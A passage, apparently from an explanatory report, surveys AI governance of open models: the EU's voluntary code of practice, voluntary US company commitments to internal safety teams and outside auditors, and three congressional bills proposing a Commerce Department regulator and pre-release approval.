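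The EU also has a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on a model.

The main US federal commitments are still voluntary. Six companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Reflection and Thinking Machines aren't among the six. The agreement follows from an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September.

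Congress is considering three major proposals for stronger measures, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One would also require approval before the release of any advanced model. None had become law by early December. Even if one passes, it will apply most directly to American developers such as Reflection and Meta, so Z.ai or Moonshot could still raise the baseline from abroad.
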